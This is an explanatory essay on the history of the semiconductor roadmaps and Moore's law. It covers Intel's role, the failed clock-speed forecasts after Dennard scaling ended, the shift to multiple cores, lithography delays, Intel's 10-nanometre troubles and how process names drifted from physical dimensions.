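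The historian Christophe Lécuyer argues in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* that Intel's leaders set up the roadmaps to control the direction and pace of innovation. Intel could keep pace with Moore's law only if other companies developed the materials and equipment it needed. By managing the roadmaps, Moore and his successors encouraged those companies to develop them on a schedule that suited Intel. Lécuyer credits this with helping Intel dominate the industry until the mid-2010s.

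The roadmap's organisers, by contrast, stated on the cover of the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2007) that it was for technology assessment only, "without regard to any commercial considerations pertaining to individual products or equipment". One company would have struggled to dictate the details, because in 2001 the working groups had 839 members, of whom 324 were American and only slightly more than half worked for chipmakers. The rest came mainly from suppliers, universities and research institutes.

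However, Lécuyer's argument does not depend on Intel having influenced the details. The roadmap committee drew up the overall table first, and the working groups patterned their tables on it. Moore chaired the 1992 workshop and Gargini later chaired the international committee, so Intel was well placed to influence the general pace. Even a schedule that favours no particular product can favour the companies that can afford to move fastest.

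By the late 1990s, chipmakers and their suppliers had factories and partnerships around the world, and an American roadmap left out many of the companies it depended on. So in April 1998 the Semiconductor Industry Association invited the trade associations of Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan to take part. Together they revised the 1997 tables that year and published the first full international edition in 1999.

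Competitors who agree on when to introduce new products would normally draw antitrust scrutiny. Flamm notes that a 1980s US law gave registered research consortia limited immunity, which protected SEMATECH and the roadmaps it led. He knew of no other high-technology industry in which all the major producers coordinated new manufacturing technology in such detail.

### The end of the international roadmap

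Keeping up with the schedule became too expensive for most companies. Kyu reports that the cost of a chip factory doubled every four years and reached $14 billion in 2015. Many companies stopped upgrading their factories. Others designed chips and paid a specialist to make them, most often Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC started in 1987 two generations behind the leaders and caught up in about ten years. A few very large companies ended up with the most advanced production.

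The last edition of the international roadmap was dated 2015, and the programme ended in 2016. The industry presented this as a change of focus. Since 2005 the roadmap had argued that much of the future value of chips would come from combining different functions, such as radio and sensors, in one package instead of shrinking transistors. A successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, adopted this wider focus and published its first report in 2017.

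The concentration of the industry is a plausible reason why the leading manufacturers would give up a shared schedule that had served them for two decades, a decision that the wider agenda does not explain. When twenty companies depend on the same suppliers and none can direct them alone, all of them gain from a public plan. A few giants can each negotiate with suppliers directly, and each has more to lose by revealing its plans to the others. The roadmap also closed at about the time when Intel, which Lécuyer credits with managing it, was losing its lead. He dates the end of Intel's dominance to the mid-2010s. The timing fits his view of the roadmaps as an instrument of Intel, but it does not show that Intel's decline caused the closure.

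### What would have happened without a roadmap

*Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* (van Gerven, 2023) quotes a magazine interview in which Moore said his law became something that "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress". This could mean that the trend would have failed without a shared plan, or only that the plan changed the trend's speed.

The first of these is hard to believe for the early period. Components per chip had grown exponentially for three decades before the Irving workshop, and the workshop took its three-year cycle from that history. Without a roadmap, the industry would probably have kept roughly the same pace for at least another generation or two, since the 1994 participants saw no fundamental physical barrier.

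The roadmap's targets did not come true just because they were published. The same committees coordinated all of them, yet the industry beat some and missed others. The roadmap forecast three-year cycles, but from 1995 to 2001 each cycle took two years. Memory capacity, however, grew more slowly than planned. The 1992 plan had 1-gigabit memories in 2001 and 4-gigabit memories in 2004, while the tables for the 2000 update put 1 gigabit in volume production in 2003 and only 2 gigabits in 2005. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of the starting date, but the chips had also become smaller than planned. The 1992 plan called for a 256-megabit memory of 320 square millimetres, and by 1999 manufacturers were making it in 132. They had used the finer features to shrink the chips, so larger chips, one of the two sources of growth that Moore had counted on in 1975, were contributing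 much less. The industry missed the roadmap's targets for processor clock speed even more clearly.

There is a better case that the roadmap caused the acceleration. SEMATECH adopted the goal of a two-year cycle in 1992, and the cycle shortened only afterward. Flamm also mentions an alternative explanation, that intensifying global competition gave every company a reason to hurry.

His price data help a little to separate the two. Quality-adjusted microprocessor prices fell by 40% a year from 1991 to 1995 and by 62% a year from 1995 to 1999. The annual rate of decline for DRAMs rose from 8% to 53%. But prices also began to fall faster for simple components that didn't need the newest processes. The rate for thyristors and rectifiers, which control electric power, rose from 1% to 13%, so something was pushing down prices across the whole industry. The much larger change in memories and microprocessors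 fits a faster succession of generations, but it doesn't show whether the roadmap or competition caused it, and prices also depend on demand and profit margins.

Once the two-year cycle had started, competition clearly did much to maintain it. Flamm describes repeated calls to slow down because the cost of new factories was hurting profits. No company could safely slow down while its rivals might continue. If the pace had depended mainly on agreement, the industry could have used the same meetings to agree on a slower one.

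*Technological innovation in the semiconductor industry* (Schaller, 2001) treats the roadmap as one important part of a broader industrial arrangement, which seems about right. The roadmap probably helped new chip generations arrive sooner by making sure suppliers were ready, and it may have mattered more as unsolved problems accumulated after 2000. The size of the effect is unknown because there was no comparable chip industry without a roadmap.

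### The learning curve as a rival explanation

Wally Rhines, a former chief executive of the chip-design software company Mentor Graphics, argues that neither Moore's forecast nor the roadmaps caused the trend. As van Gerven explains, Rhines sees it as a case of the learning curve, the tendency of costs to fall as manufacturers gain experience. In its usual form, the cost of a unit is

c = c₁ · X^(−b)

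where X is the total number of units produced so far, c₁ is the cost of the first unit and b measures how fast the industry learns. Each doubling of cumulative output cuts the cost by the same percentage, which makes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

On a learning curve, cost falls exponentially over time if cumulative output grows exponentially. For example, if each doubling of cumulative output cuts cost by 30% and cumulative output doubles every year, cost falls by 30% a year, and a chart of cost over time looks just like Moore's law. The two explanations give different forecasts only when the growth rate of cumulative output changes. If it doubled every two years instead, the learning curve would predict a fall in cost of about 16% a year, even if the industry still believed in its old schedule.

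Rhines's main evidence is that the inflation-adjusted cost of a switch follows one straight line from vacuum tubes through single transistors to integrated circuits. This counts strongly against the idea that the roadmaps created the trend, because much of the line is older than they are. It does less to explain the shift from three-year to two-year generations in the 1990s. For learning alone to account for that shift, either cumulative output would have had to grow faster or the industry would have had to learn more from each doubling of output. Causation also runs both ways, since people buy more switches when they are cheaper.

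The learning curve also doesn't show how the cost comes down. In the 1992 plan, the cost of processing a square centimetre of silicon hardly changed, and almost all the savings came from fitting more into it. On those figures, the experience that mattered was in making smaller features, which required new machines and materials at each step and companies willing to pay for them. Rhines expects the cost of a switch to keep falling "indefinitely" after transistors stop shrinking. That forecast depends on another technology replacing the silicon chip, as the chip replaced single transistors, and the curve doesn't show what that technology will be or when it will arrive.

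## The processor speeds that were forecast and never came

Each tick of a processor's clock allows one step of work, and a 3 gigahertz (GHz) clock ticks 3 billion times a second. Clock speeds rose exponentially for decades alongside transistor counts, and the roadmap committee expected both to continue. In its 2003 tables, it forecast 23 GHz for 2013, but a leading Intel desktop processor of that year ran at 3.5 GHz. The committee had usually erred in the other direction, expecting new process generations later than chipmakers reached them, and those errors were much smaller.

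### Why smaller transistors ran faster without overheating

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink all of a transistor's dimensions and its voltage by the same factor s, which is about 0.7 for a traditional process generation.

The capacitance C of the transistor's gate, meaning the charge it holds per volt, is proportional to the gate's area divided by the thickness of the insulator under it. It therefore changes by s²/s = s. The time the transistor needs to switch is roughly

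delay = C · V / I

where V is the voltage and I is the current. The current also falls by s, so the delay changes by s · s / s = s, and the clock can run 1/s ≈ 1.4 times as fast. A transistor that switches f times a second uses power of about

P = C · V² · f

which changes by s · s² · (1/s) = s², or about half. The transistor also takes up half the area. Engineers could thus fit twice as many transistors into the same space and run them 1.4 times as fast, with no more heat per square millimetre.

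This only works if the voltage keeps falling. A transistor switches on when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold, and its speed depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds that threshold, so designers have to lower the two together. But even a switched-off transistor leaks current, and the leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls. At a typical rate of tenfold per 100 millivolts, lowering the threshold from 400 to 280 millivolts multiplies the leakage by about 16. Shrinking the transistor doesn't improve this rate, which depends mainly on temperature. Dennard and his colleagues pointed out in 1974 that this part of a transistor's behaviour does not scale.

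For decades the leakage was too small to matter much. That changed in the early 2000s, when parts of the transistor were approaching molecular and atomic dimensions, according to the overview of *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2013). Lowering the voltage further would have caused too much leakage.

If the voltage stays fixed while designers keep raising the clock speed by a factor of 1.4 per generation, the power of each transistor is multiplied by 0.7 × 1 × 1.4 ≈ 1. Each transistor uses about as much power as before in half the area, so power per unit of area doubles.

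The industry was already close to this position while clock speeds were still rising. *System Drivers* (2001), the roadmap's chapter on the main types of chip, reported that voltage had historically fallen only to 0.85 of its previous value each generation, while clock speed doubled. The table compares that record with the two simpler cases.

| Change per generation | Voltage scales fully | Voltage fixed | Historical record |
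|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | × 0.7 | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
| Voltage | × 0.7 | × 1 | × 0.85 |
| Clock speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | × 2 |
| Power per transistor | × 0.5 | × 1 | × 1 |
| Power per unit of area | × 1 | × 2 | × 2 |

The last column is rough because it assumes that the average transistor switches in the same share of clock ticks as before. It still suggests that power density was doubling every generation even before voltage scaling ended. The clock trend depended on early chips running cool enough that later ones could run hotter, up to a limit.

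Once a chip reaches its heat limit and its voltage is fixed, designers have to slow the clock or leave more of the chip idle at any moment. By the same formula, if the number of transistors per unit of area doubles each generation and the same share of them switch in each cycle, the clock has to fall by 30% per generation to keep power density constant. Designers can instead hold the clock steady by, for example, filling more of the chip with memory, which switches less often than logic.

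### The targets and the products

The table compares the clock targets in three editions of the roadmap with an Intel desktop processor from each year. The 1999 targets come from *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics*, and the 2003 targets from its 2003 edition. The 2001 targets come from Allan, Edenfeld and colleagues (2002), who summarised the *2001 Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors*. All speeds are in gigahertz.

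| Year | 1999 edition | 2001 edition | 2003 edition | Intel desktop processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.8 | 1.7 | – | 2.0 (Pentium 4) |
| 2003 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.2 (Pentium 4) |
| 2004 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.8 (Pentium 4) |
| 2005 | 3.5 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 3.8 (Pentium 4) |
| 2007 | – | 6.7 | 9.3 | 3.0 (Core 2) |
| 2010 | – | 11.5 | 15.1 | 3.3 (Core i7) |
| 2013 | – | 19.3 | 23.0 | 3.5 (Core i7) |

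The forecasts were good until 2004, though those in the 1999 edition were too low. Intel reached 3.8 GHz in November 2004, when that edition had forecast about 3 GHz. The committee raised its targets in 2001 and raised most of them again in 2003, with a target of 53 GHz for 2018. Clock speeds stopped rising about a year later. Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* (2014) observed that, almost ten years after the 3.8 GHz chips, standard commercial processors had not doubled that speed.

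The three editions used slightly different measures of clock speed. The 1999 tables had one row for the local clock, which drives small regions of a chip, and another for signals that cross the whole chip. The forecasts in the second row were much lower, at 2 GHz for 2005, 3 GHz for 2011 and 3.6 GHz for 2014. By 2001 the committee had dropped that row. Designers had learned to let a signal take several clock cycles to cross the chip, so long wires no longer limited the clock speed.

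That correction was technically sound, but it removed the more accurate forecast. The across-chip row was too low for 2005 but close to the speeds of the chips Intel was selling in 2011 and 2014. The match was luck, since heat stopped clock speeds from rising, while the row was based on the limits of wires.

Press reports added some confusion about the dates. Robertson (2001), in *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap*, gave the 1999 targets as 2.1 GHz in 2001 and 3.5 GHz in 2004, each a year earlier than in the original table. He was probably using the 2000 update, which had brought the schedule forward.

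Some forecasts outside the roadmap were even higher. Semiconductor Engineering quotes Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief technology officer, as predicting in April 2002 that processors would reach 30 GHz and 10 billion transistors by 2010. His clock speed was slightly below the historical trend, since doubling every two years from the roadmap's 2.3 GHz for 2002 gives 37 GHz in 2010. The 2001 roadmap's target for 2010, 11.5 GHz, was about three and a half times too high, but the extrapolated 37 GHz would have been eleven times too high.

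Other people's trend charts also included the official targets. *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, a chart from Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, covers 1976 to 2016. According to its source note, the data up to 1999 come from a study of computer prices, and the data from 2001 onwards are targets from the roadmap's 2002 update. Much of the chart's straight line is therefore itself an extrapolation.

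### From 41% a year to 4%

Later accounts report that the roadmap's assumed growth in clock speed fell from 41% a year in 2001 to 4% in 2013. Growth of 41% a year compounds to 62-fold over twelve years, and 4% to 1.6-fold. The original tables, however, show a smaller cut.

| Edition | Period | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 1999–2014 | 17% |
| 2001 | 2001–2016 | 21% |
| 2003 | 2003–2018 | 21% |
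| 2005 | Through 2022 | About 17% |
| 2007 | Long range | About 8% |
| 2011 | Long range | 4% |
| 2013 | Near and long term | 4% |

The 2001 edition forecast growth from 1.7 GHz in 2001 to 19.3 GHz in 2013, which is 11.5-fold. The historical rate was 41% a year, a doubling with each two-year generation, and the 2001 committee meant its forecast to follow that rate only for the first few years. The later figures are hard to compare exactly, because the committee changed its definition of the clock again before 2011. But the revisions were clearly downward, and almost all of the reduction came in 2007 and later, after clock speeds had already stopped rising.

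The 2007 edition put that year's clock speed at 4.7 GHz, half of what the 2003 edition had projected, and projected growth of at most 1.25 times per generation, or about 8% a year. IBM did sell a 4.7 GHz server processor in 2007, but Intel's desktop chips ran at about 3 GHz. Even the lower projection was too optimistic for most products, since 8% annual growth from 4.7 GHz gives about 7.5 GHz in 2013.

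### A source of growth that was running out

The 2001 committee did see that part of the clock speed trend was ending, and it reached that conclusion as Moore had in 1975, by splitting the growth into its causes. *System Drivers* divided the doubling per generation into two factors of 1.4, one from faster transistors and the other from doing less work in each clock cycle.

Designers divide an instruction into a series of steps, called a pipeline, and each step must finish within one tick. Shorter steps allow a faster clock. Engineers measure a step's length in inverter delays, the time one simple logic gate needs to drive four copies of itself. A tick lasted 32 of these delays in the 180-nanometre generation and 26 in the 130-nanometre generation.

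The number of delays per tick could not keep falling for long. The circuits that pass results from one step to the next use up two or three delays, which is a much larger share of an 8-delay tick than of a 32-delay one. A clock pulse shorter than six to eight delays would not form properly. Some basic operations, such as adding two 64-bit numbers or fetching data from the nearest memory, made 14 to 16 delays the practical minimum. The committee therefore assumed that the tick would shrink to 16 delays in the 90-nanometre generation and stay there, after which the clock could speed up only as fast as the transistors did.

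This reasoning accounts for the numbers in the 2001 table. Shortening the tick from 26 delays to 16 makes the clock 1.6 times as fast. Transistors improving by 17% a year for four years add a factor of 1.9. Together they give 3.05-fold growth between 2001 and 2005, close to the table's 3.07. From 2005 to 2016, the table's growth averages 17% a year, the rate for transistors alone.

Over the next few years, however, the committee cut the minimum clock cycle from 16 gate delays to 12. That change alone lets a clock run a third faster, and it probably explains most of the increase in the 2003 targets.

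Moore's version of this method worked because the sources of growth he expected to last did last. The 2001 committee expected faster transistors to keep producing faster clocks. Transistors did keep getting faster for a while, but designers could no longer use all of that speed because it took too much power.

### The power warnings and the end of Tejas

Engineers knew about the power problem in the 1990s. In 1995 Bijan Davari, Dennard and Ghavam Shahidi published guidelines for shrinking transistors up to 2004. They explained why the threshold voltage could not scale with everything else, but expected leakage to stay manageable over that period. According to Semiconductor Engineering, Fred Pollack of Intel showed a chart in 1999 comparing processors' power density with that of a hot plate, a nuclear reactor, a rocket nozzle and the surface of the sun.

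*System Drivers* calculated that processors built with existing techniques would exceed the power limits of their packages more than twentyfold by the end of the forecast period, and Allan and colleagues put the excess at more than 25-fold. These calculations appeared in the same edition of the roadmap as the target of 28.8 GHz for 2016. The committee treated the excess as a problem for designers to solve and kept the target.

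The 2003 edition made the conflict worse. For 2007, the 2001 edition had assumed 0.7 volts and 6.7 GHz within a power limit of 190 watts. The 2003 edition assumed 1.1 volts and 9.3 GHz within 189 watts. Since power depends on V² · f, the 2003 figures require 3.4 times as much power for the same switching capacitance. The committee had recognised that voltage was falling more slowly than planned, but it didn't lower its clock speed forecast to match.

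Intel had already changed course in May 2004, when it cancelled Tejas, the planned successor to the Pentium 4, and turned to processors with two cores, each of which can run a program on its own. The Pentium 4 line reached high clock speeds by using a long pipeline with very short steps, and Tejas was to continue that approach. In October 2004 Intel also dropped a planned 4 GHz Pentium 4.

The 2005 edition, published more than a year after the cancellation, still projected that clock speed would grow as fast as transistor speed, at about 17% a year through 2022. The committee did not include the maximum allowable power in its clock model until 2007. The official forecast thus lagged the Tejas decision by more than three years, the roadmap's own power calculation by about six, and Pollack's chart by eight.

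The delay was probably due partly to the roadmap's figures also being targets. A committee that sees its numbers as goals has less reason to lower them when they start to look unrealistic. Lack of information is a poor explanation, since Intel employees helped write the roadmap.

The working groups' method was also circular. *System Drivers* explains that people used the past growth of clock speeds to set how fast future transistors must switch. Chip designers then used those transistor targets to forecast clock speeds. The agreement between the two rows of the table was therefore weak evidence for either, since both came from the same historical trend. Meeting the transistor target also made the power problem worse, because faster transistors needed thinner insulators and leaked more current.

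The two rows diverged in 2007. That edition kept the target for transistor speed at 17% growth a year, as Imai (2008) reported at a Japanese roadmap workshop, but cut the expected growth in clock speed to 8%. By 2013 the committee was also lowering the transistor target, because clock speeds growing by only 4% a year no longer required such fast transistors.

Slides by Naffziger (2006) show why designers struggled to gain a little more speed. Among chips of the same design, maximum clock speed varied by a factor of only 1.25, while leakage varied by a factor of more than three. Raising the voltage to reach a target speed increased power with the square of the voltage. If the clock rises in proportion to the voltage, total power grows with the cube of the voltage, so a 20% faster clock needs about 73% more power.

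### More cores instead of faster ones

The same cubic relation made several slower cores attractive. *System Drivers* gives the example of replacing one core with two that run at half the clock speed and half the voltage. The pair can do as much work in total, and its power is

2 · C · (V/2)² · (f/2) = C · V² · f / 4

or a quarter of the original. In practice, leakage prevents designers from halving the voltage. A more modest cut of 15% in both voltage and clock gives two cores that together do up to 1.7 times the work for 1.23 times the power. If the voltage cannot fall at all, two cores at half speed use as much power as one at full speed and do no more work. Multiple cores therefore eased the power limit without removing it.

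The alternative was to use the extra transistors to build one larger, more complex core, but this had become inefficient. By Pollack's rule of thumb, a new core design took two to three times the area of its predecessor in the same manufacturing process but was only 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. Two copies of the old core would fit into a similar area and could do up to twice the work.

The 2001 committee had foreseen this change. It expected processors to have several cores from the 130-nanometre generation onwards, with the number doubling each generation. Server processors did gain many cores, but Intel's mainstream desktop chips had four cores in 2007 and still had four at the start of 2017.

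Transistor growth barely slowed when clock speeds stopped rising. Intel's single-core Pentium 4 design of 2004 had 125 million transistors, and its four-core desktop processor of early 2011 had about a billion, including a graphics processor. The count grew eightfold in seven years, doubling about every 28 months, while the clock speed fell from 3.8 GHz to 3.4 GHz. In *System Drivers Summary* (2013), the roadmap committee still used a 1.6-fold increase in transistors per generation. Gelsinger's forecast of 10 billion transistors by 2010 was also too high. Intel's largest processor that year had 2.3 billion, so he was off by a factor of about four, compared with about nine for clock speed.

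Users lost an improvement that had needed no effort from them. A faster clock speeds up almost any program, including one written years earlier. Extra cores help a single program only if programmers can divide its work into parts that run at the same time. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the limit. If a share p of the work can be divided among n cores, the program runs faster by a factor of

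1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

If 90% of a program's work can be divided among cores, eight cores make it 4.7 times as fast, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast. If only half of the work can be divided, the program can become at most twice as fast.

Individual cores kept improving because designers found ways to do more work per tick, but without faster clocks they improved more slowly. A footnote in the 2001 committee's *System Drivers* had predicted that processor marketing would shift from frequency to "throughput" or "utility". Throughput, the total work a chip completes in a given time, could keep rising as cores were added, even if a program that used only one core gained little.

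## The slowdown in transistor scaling

Transistor density stayed close to its old trend for about ten years after clock speeds levelled off in 2004, although gate lengths had almost stopped shrinking. Commentators announced the end of Moore's law many times in those years, often without saying which quantity had stopped growing. Density growth and the pace of new generations then slowed, and Intel disagreed with some economists about whether transistors were still getting cheaper at the old rate.

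### When each measure slowed

| Measure | Before | After | Approximate date of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate length | Shrank every generation | 35 nm to 34 nm in ten years | 2005 |
| Logic density | Doubled every 2 years | Doubles every 3.6 to 4.1 years | 2014 |
| Time between generations | 2 years | 2.5 to 3 years, once 5 at Intel | 2014 |
| Area of an on-chip memory cell | Shrank every generation | No change from 2020 to 2023 | 2020 |

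Intel's 65-nanometre process of 2005 had gates about 35 nanometres long. Around 2016, SemiWiki, a website on chip design, reported that the gates in phone chips sold as "14 nm" and "16 nm" were still about 34 nanometres long. A very short gate loses control of the current beneath it, so engineers raised density mainly by moving gates and wires closer together.

By Intel's count, its 45-nanometre process of 2007 held 3.3 million transistors per square millimetre and its 14-nanometre process of 2014 held 37.5 million, a doubling every two years. At that rate, density would have reached about 1,700 million by late 2025, more than five times that of TSMC's N2, the densest process to enter volume production then. The analysis firm TechInsights put N2 at 313 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 18A and TSMC's N2 process nodes compared*.

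Another count, reported by TrendForce (2025), gives N2 only 236 million transistors per square millimetre. The two counts also differ on Intel's 18A process, with 238 million in the first and 184 million in the second, but in both N2 is about 1.3 times as dense as 18A. Density figures are therefore more reliable for comparing processes within one count than for measuring growth across several counts.

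Scaling slowed more abruptly for memory cells than for logic. Processors hold their working data in SRAM, a fast memory built from the same transistors as the logic. SemiWiki's *TSMC's N2 process has a major advantage over Intel's 18A* gives an SRAM cell area of 0.021 square micrometres for both TSMC's 5-nanometre process of 2020 and its N3E process of 2023. N2 reduced the area to 0.0175, so density rose by a factor of only 1.2 in five years.

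The longer interval between generations is less new. Holt recalled in *Moore's Law* (2016) that three years was common in the 1970s and the interval then varied from one to five years before the industry pushed for two in the 1990s. Going from two years back to three would by itself reduce the growth rate by a third, but most of the recent slowdown comes from smaller gains in each generation.

### Late lithography and the missing wafers

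Chipmakers print circuits by shining light through a lens system onto a wafer. The finest pattern that one exposure can print has a half-pitch, meaning half the distance from one line to the next, of

half-pitch = k₁ · λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. The factor k₁ depends on the process and can't go below 0.25. Finer patterns therefore need a shorter wavelength or a larger aperture, which cannot exceed 1 in air.

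In 2001 the chip industry planned to shorten the wavelength of the light used in lithography from 193 nanometres to 157, according to *Review of the 2001 ITRS update* (Shelden, 2002). The change was expected to carry optical lithography through the 65-nanometre generation, which the industry's roadmap dated to 2007. From the 45-nanometre generation, due in 2010, chipmakers would need extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) or electron beams.

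| Method | Typical NA | Finest half-pitch | Planned for | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 193 nm in air | 0.93 | 52 nm | – | Already in use |
| 157 nm | 0.93 | 42 nm | 2007 | Intel dropped it in 2003, and no factory adopted it |
| 193 nm through water | 1.35 | 36 nm | – | Volume production from about 2007 |
| EUV, 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 10 nm | 2004, later 2010 | Volume production from 2018–2019 |

Ordinary lens glass absorbs 157-nanometre light, so lens makers had to use calcium fluoride crystals, which blurred the image slightly because they bend light differently depending on its polarisation. Engineers then found that filling the gap between lens and wafer with water allowed an aperture above 1. This let the old wavelength print finer lines than 157-nanometre light could in air, as the table shows. Neither 157-nanometre lithography nor electron projection reached volume production.

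EUV was much harder to replace, and harder to build. Air and glass absorb it, so the machines work in a vacuum and use mirrors. Each mirror loses about 30% of the light, which leaves less than 3% after ten mirrors. For years the light sources were too weak to expose wafers at a commercial speed. Samsung and TSMC brought EUV into production in 2018 and 2019, about fifteen years after the first planned date. According to AnandTech's *IFS Reborn as Intel Foundry*, products from Intel's first EUV process were on the market in early 2024.

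While EUV was delayed, chipmakers used multiple patterning, which builds up one layer of fine lines from several rounds of exposure, deposition and etching. Double patterning halves the distance between lines but adds steps, so the first effect of the delay was to make wafers more expensive. Density kept doubling every two years until 2014 without EUV, and a forecaster who took EUV's missed 2010 date as the end of the trend would have been at least four years early.

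TSMC is now postponing the next machine, high-NA EUV, in the same way. It raises the numerical aperture to 0.55. *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that none of the company's processes through 2029 will need it. A TSMC executive called the machines very expensive. Intel plans to use them from 2027 or 2028.

Chipmakers never moved to wafers larger than the 300-millimetre standard. According to *Looking to the Future* (2024), the first American roadmap projected wafers of up to 400 millimetres by 2007. In 2008 Intel, Samsung and TSMC set 2012 as the target for pilot production on 450-millimetre wafers, which have 2.25 times the area of 300-millimetre ones. The lithography supplier ASML suspended its work on them in 2013, and by 2017 the chipmakers had ended their joint programme. *Semiconductor industry now "barely in the 18 nm generation"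 according to IEEE* (Frazzoli, 2020) reported that in 2020 the successor to the international roadmap still listed 450-millimetre wafers only as a possibility.

A larger wafer spreads the cost of each processing step over more chips, but it does not increase transistor density. Spreading the cost works poorly for lithography, because the machine still has to expose the wafer one small field at a time. As lithography took a larger share of the cost, the case for larger wafers weakened. Suppliers would also have had to redesign their equipment for very few customers.

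### Intel's 10-nanometre process

Intel's most damaging delay came soon after transistor density stopped following its old trend. In 2012 the company planned to introduce its 10-nanometre process in 2015. In July 2015 it postponed the introduction to the second half of 2017, and in April 2018 it delayed volume production to 2019. It shipped a single laptop processor in small numbers in 2018, with the graphics section switched off. Laptops with the first high-volume 10-nanometre processors reached shops in 2019, four years after the original date.

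Intel's 10-nanometre process aimed for 100.8 million transistors per square millimetre, 2.7 times the density of its 14-nanometre process, whereas a normal generation doubles density. Intel reduced the distance between its finest wires from 52 nanometres to 36. This required quadruple patterning, because in practice one exposure through water can print lines about 80 nanometres apart, and double patterning reduces this to about 40. Intel also introduced cobalt wiring in the lowest layers and placed electrical contacts directly above the working part of the gate, which earlier designs had avoided. With so many changes at once, Intel struggled to get enough working chips from each wafer.

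TSMC took smaller steps. Its 10-nanometre process was in products in 2017 and its 7-nanometre process in 2018, with the finest wires 40 nanometres apart, which double patterning could still produce. It added an EUV version of the 7-nanometre process in 2019 and a 5-nanometre process in 2020. Samsung started 10-nanometre production in 2016, moved to 7 nanometres with EUV from late 2018 and reached 5 nanometres in 2020. The names exaggerate Intel's lag. All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* points out that Intel's "10 nm" is about as dense as its two rivals' "7 nm". Even so, Intel had lost its clear lead and reached that density a year after TSMC.

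This was mostly Intel's failure. TSMC reached a similar density earlier, using the same wavelength of light and no EUV, so it was physically possible. But physical limits made the mistake easier to make. If EUV had arrived in 2010, Intel could have printed its wires in one exposure rather than several.

The step's 2.7-fold increase was 1.4 doublings, or nearly three years of growth on the old trend, so arrival in late 2017 would have kept Intel roughly on schedule. It arrived two years later. TSMC's equivalent was less than a year behind the same trend line, so a chart of Intel's products alone showed a much sharper break than a chart of the industry's best products.

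Fewer companies were left to make up for such a failure. Digital News Asia's *Doomsday prediction for transistors* counted 19 makers of cutting-edge logic chips in 2001 and four in 2016. One of the four, GlobalFoundries, gave up its 7-nanometre process in 2018. If TSMC had made the same choices as Intel, transistor density could have stalled across the industry.

### What a process name measures

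The roadmap committees named each generation after the half-pitch of its tightest metal wiring, which used to be about the same as the gate length. Frazzoli recounts the committee's history of how the names changed. In the 1990s companies wanted names that sounded more advanced, so the industry averaged the half-pitch with the gate length, which had become shorter. Later some companies used the gate length alone. Finally, the number in each new name was set at 70% of the previous one, whatever the dimensions on the chip. According to All About Industries, the names became completely separate from the physical dimensions at about the 22- and 28-nanometre generations.

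By the committee's figures, the most advanced logic chips of 2020 had wires 36 nanometres apart. Manufacturers sold this as "5 nm", but under the original definition, which used half the distance between wires (the half-pitch), it was an 18-nanometre process. Shrinking from 130 nanometres in 2001 to 5 nanometres in 2020 takes nine steps, each multiplying the size by 0.7, or one step every 2.1 years. Shrinking to 18 nanometres takes only five and a half steps, or one every 3.4 years. A chart of process names would therefore show the two-year cycle continuing through 2020, even though the half-pitch had fallen behind it.

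Half-pitch overstates the slowdown, however, because density rose faster than line spacing alone would allow. Designers build logic from standard cells, small blocks that each perform one simple operation, and have made these cells shorter. SemiAnalysis' *Clash of the Foundries* explains that moving the power wiring to the back of the chip lets a cell six wiring tracks high shrink to five or fewer. Going from six tracks to five fits 20% more cells into the same area with no finer features. Shortening cells resembles the "cleverness" that Moore separated out in 1975, and it has the same weakness as a basis for extrapolation, because designers can remove each track only once.

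The names also misled people in the opposite direction. The successor roadmap's committee complained that talk of processes below 1 nanometre made the end of scaling seem close, when real features could keep shrinking for another ten years.

### What the final roadmap forecast for 2021

The committee's earlier warnings about limits had been fairly accurate. In 2001 the ITRS said that most known technologies would reach or approach their limits in 10 to 15 years and called for research on replacements for the flat transistor. Intel replaced it in 2012 with the finFET, in which the gate wraps around three sides of a thin vertical fin of silicon.

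The final edition, published in 2016, forecast that transistors would stop shrinking by 2021. MIT Technology Review's *Chip Makers Admit Transistors Are About to Stop Shrinking* (2016) explained that making them smaller would no longer be economical. Two years earlier, the previous edition had projected that gates would keep shrinking until at least 2028. According to HPCwire, the committee expected gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate surrounds the channel, in about 2019. After that, it expected chipmakers to stack transistors in layers and density to grow faster than Moore's law predicts.

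| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Shrinking ends in 2021 | Continued slowly, with denser processes planned through 2029 |
| Gate-all-around transistors in about 2019 | Samsung in 2023, Intel and TSMC in late 2025 |
| Stacking speeds up growth in density | True of flash memory, but logic slowed |

The date for Samsung comes from SemiWiki, which also expected stacked logic transistors in about 2029. These transistors were still laboratory demonstrations in late 2024, judging by the conference papers that Semiconductor Digest summarised. TSMC's processes for 2029 use a single layer of gate-all-around transistors.

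The committee correctly predicted that cost would become the main obstacle, but it was too pessimistic about finFETs and too optimistic about their replacement. It expected a faster trend to begin just as the old one ended, but finFETs lasted about six years longer than planned because the replacement was late.

The professional body IEEE took over the forecasts. Its *More Moore* (2020) predicted that shrinking would end in about 2028, with no room for further two-dimensional reduction after 2031, and that gate length would level off near 12 nanometres. Within four years of the final edition, the predicted end date had moved seven to ten years later, about as far as that edition had moved it earlier.

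The changes in the targets for each generation are more informative. The table compares IEEE's targets with those in *More Moore* (2015), the corresponding chapter of the final ITRS edition. Both sets are for generations two to three years apart.

| Target per generation | Final edition | 2020 successor |
|---|---|---|
| Higher clock speed | Over 30% | Over 15% |
| Less energy per switch | Over 50% | Over 30% |
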